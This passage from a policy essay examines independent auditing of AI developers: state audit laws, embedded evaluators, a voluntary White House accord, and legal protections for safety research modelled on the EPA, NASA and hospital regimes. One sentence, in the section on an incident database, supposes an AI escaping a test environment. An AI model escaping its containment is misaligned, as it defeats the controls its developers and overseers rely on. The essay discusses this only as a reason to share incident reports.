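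There is good evidence from pollution control that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and someone checks their work. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent someone to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and those factories then cut their pollution.

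The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Checking a chimney is also much easier than checking a safety evaluation, for which experts may not agree on the right method. Still, none of the arrangements now planned for AI companies has all three of the experiment's features.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the public may see | What has happened |
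|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer hires the auditor | A high-level summary | Audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | The auditor's client, if it wants an audit | Nothing the client must publish | Registry due by 2029, criteria for auditors by 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer chooses, with no law on who pays | Whatever the evaluator's agreement allows | Anthropic and OpenAI made pledges in September 2026 |
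| White House accord | The developer, as far as the law is concerned | No enforceable duty to publish | Six companies signed on 29 September 2026 |

### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois will require auditors to check whether a large developer has substantially complied with SB 315. The auditors must have access to all the material they reasonably need. They must explain any serious departures from the law and assess the company's internal controls. Their report must disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency can read the full report.

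Such an audit should reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. It would be less effective with a company that promised very little, because the auditor mainly compares the company's conduct with the law and its own framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests they did not expect the audits to burden them much, or wanted less careful competitors to face the same checks.

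An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but legislators dropped the requirement. They also took audit requirements out of bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology groups had complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no proper standards.

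AB 1405 responds to that complaint. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or carry out the audits it covers, and the public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters. The auditors will pay annual fees. The state agency responsible for the registry estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on the same day as SB 813, which requires the state to set criteria for expert auditors called independent verification organisations. CIO Dive describes the two laws as a framework for evaluation by third parties, though neither requires any company to have an audit.

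The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would go further. Under the text that the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) published in July, federally licensed organisations would assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and risk monitoring are adequate. These auditors could object to a framework that omitted an important test, which would be hard for auditors who only checked compliance.

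### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders, and for the government to block the release of any model that failed. Two years earlier, the company had said only that the law would probably come to require some form of outside testing, and that the details needed more work.

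The framework that Anthropic published alongside his essay would give evaluators unredacted risk reports, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. The evaluators would publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims. They would have to keep trade secrets and security details private but could otherwise criticise the company freely. OpenAI, by contrast, has required outside testers to get its approval before publishing. Anthropic also suggested paying evaluators from public or pooled funds so that they would not depend on any one developer.

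In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could avoid the timing problem because they would already be inside the company when a new model was ready. But either company can choose evaluators it likes, limit what they see or end the arrangement. The nearest public example so far seems to be METR and Redwood's October review of OpenAI's internal systems, which found weaknesses but did not verify the fixes.

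On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". No court can enforce it, and a company could withdraw without breaking any law. Still, investors may come to expect the audits, and a company that falsely told the public it had an auditor could be sued for deception.

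### The case for protecting companies that investigate

A company that lets in an outside auditor might also give a future plaintiff a detailed record of its model's flaws. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July paper about insurance for AI agents, that liability makes companies behave badly after an accident. They write that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer to pay lawyers rather than safety engineers, and that findings are "buried to avoid creating evidence of negligence". They want governments to change liability law and the rules on discovery so that companies have less reason to hide or destroy what they learn.

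The claim rests mainly on experience with cyberattacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and colleagues (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed dozens of people who respond to data breaches. They found that lawyers trying to preserve attorney-client privilege often told investigators not to recommend improvements, kept the findings from the company's own technical staff, and sometimes stopped investigators from writing a report at all. A company could then lose the benefit of an investigation it had paid for.

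That is strong evidence about investigations after an attack, but weaker evidence about AI companies' tests before a release, which Trout and colleagues do not study directly. Many of the contributors work for insurers or a company that underwrites AI risks, and those firms would benefit from better information about accidents. However, their account closely resembles what researchers at Meta said about its lawyers.

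### Four kinds of shelter

American law already protects some people who look for danger or try to fix it. These protections cover different things, and evidence on how well they work is limited.

**Repairs after an accident.** Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence, a defect or a missing warning. They may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that the repair was possible if the company denies this. Federal courts have generally held that the rule covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it. An AI company that strengthened its safeguards after an accident could keep the change from the jury but might have to produce the report explaining why it was needed.

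The rule probably doesn't make companies much safer. In *Ault*, which limited California's version of the rule, the judges thought it unrealistic that a large manufacturer would leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of one repair out of court. The same reasoning suggests that protecting repairs matters less than protecting the search for problems, since a company doesn't expect lawsuits over a danger it has never found.

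Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that find and report their own violations. Under the current policy, a company that meets nine conditions pays nothing for the seriousness of the offence, though the EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the law. The company must have found the violation through a regular audit or compliance system, report it within 21 days and usually correct it within 60. Repeat offenders and companies that have caused serious harm do not qualify. A company that finds the violation voluntarily by other means but meets the remaining conditions gets a 75% reduction.

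Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after an inspection or other enforcement action, so leniency for self-reporting seems to work best when the regulator is already a threat. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities which confessed and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, though these facilities may have been better run to begin with. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that companies mostly confessed to minor offences such as record-keeping failures.

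An EPA-style policy would take nothing from victims, because it reduces fines without hiding documents. But California fines AI companies at most $1 million per violation, so the chance to avoid a fine would give them little reason to run an expensive test. Leniency would be worth more in Europe, where fines are much larger.

**Confidential reports from pilots.** In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, and all 92 people on board died. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots did not trust it because the FAA could punish them. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to discipline pilots, took over running it.

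NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before sharing them. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the event involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to warn the industry about hazards. Nobody has worked out how many lives this has saved, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. NASA cautions that the number of reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary.

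Trout and colleagues want a similar database for AI accidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If an AI escaped from a test environment, other developers could learn about it before making the same mistake. The database would help less with dangers that only a deliberate evaluation would reveal, because developers, like pilots, would be reporting things that had already happened to them.

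The legal protection most relevant to safety testing comes from the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which covers analyses of medical errors. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a federally listed patient safety organisation, which compares it with mistakes elsewhere. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain that analysis or use it in court. They can still get the patient's medical records, which the hospital would have kept anyway, and question the doctors and nurses about what happened.

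By 2019 about 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, according to the inspector general of the US health department. Four in five of those hospitals said the feedback had helped prevent harm, though this is their own opinion and not a measured fall in deaths or injuries.

Courts have also limited the privilege. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the privilege to withhold reports on medical errors that state law already required it to make. If Congress gave AI companies a similar privilege, the same reasoning would probably exclude any test records that the law already required them to keep. A law that requires more tests could therefore reduce what the privilege protects.

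### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

The first draft of California's SB 813, in 2025, would have given AI companies a much broader protection. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it offered certified developers an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's facts are true. Private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified the developers, and the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those organisations. In *SB 813 (McNerney)*, the Senate Judiciary Committee called the bill an "immunity shield" against claims for injury and property damage.

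The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies, opposed it. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), under a version dated 1 May 2025 courts would instead have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. To overcome that presumption, a plaintiff would have had to produce evidence against a company that already had an official certificate.

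Neither protection survived in the text that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. That text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption of care. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit's having followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A company can therefore show a jury that it had such an audit, and the jury can decide how much that matters.

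The final law also doesn't certify developers. The state will designate expert auditors and must publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. Auditors may accept a normal fee from the company they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. They must be free of the company's control and report to the state every year on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest. The first criteria are due by 1 January 2028.

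In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, still calls it a landmark and a sign that California is leading while Washington does not act. The bill may help build a profession of competent auditors, but it gives companies little new reason to hire them. A favorable audit could help a company in court, while an unfavorable one would add to the records that plaintiffs can request.

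Brundage et al. and Trout et al. would probably both accept the decision to drop the immunity. Brundage et al. want safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, but only if they leave no gap in liability and require auditors to follow good practice. Trout et al. warn against granting blanket immunity in exchange for certification. A company with such immunity would have a strong reason to pass the test but much less reason to look for dangers the test missed.

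### What victims would lose

The main objection to any legal privilege for safety research is that it could hide evidence victims need. If Meta could have sent its research to a safety organisation and kept the analysis out of court, Kaley's lawyers would have had a much weaker case for punitive damages in Los Angeles, and the public might never have read the research.

Supporters reply that the law can protect a company's analysis while leaving the underlying facts open, as it does in hospitals. This is harder for AI because the results of a safety evaluation exist only if the company decides to run it, whereas doctors create a patient's chart in the course of treatment, whether or not the hospital later investigates. If a court treats the prompts, answers and scores as facts, the company still has to hand over the most damaging part of the evaluation, but if the court treats them as analysis,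 the victim may get almost no evidence.

One possible compromise is for a court to let the victim's experts rerun the test on the version of the AI model that caused the harm, if the company has kept it. They might prove that the model was dangerous without seeing the company's results. They would usually still need internal records to prove that the company knew of the danger, which matters most for punitive damages. The victim could recover the cost of the injury, while a company that had tested would be less likely to pay extra damages for having done so. In the first section's example, lowering a knowing company's damages from 300 to 175 would be enough to make testing worthwhile again.

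A shelter like this would be too generous to a company that found a serious danger and released the model anyway. Lawmakers could borrow the EPA's conditions and protect the company's analysis only if it reported the danger to a regulator promptly and fixed it within a set time. Otherwise, a jury could see the test results and everything the company's staff had written about them.
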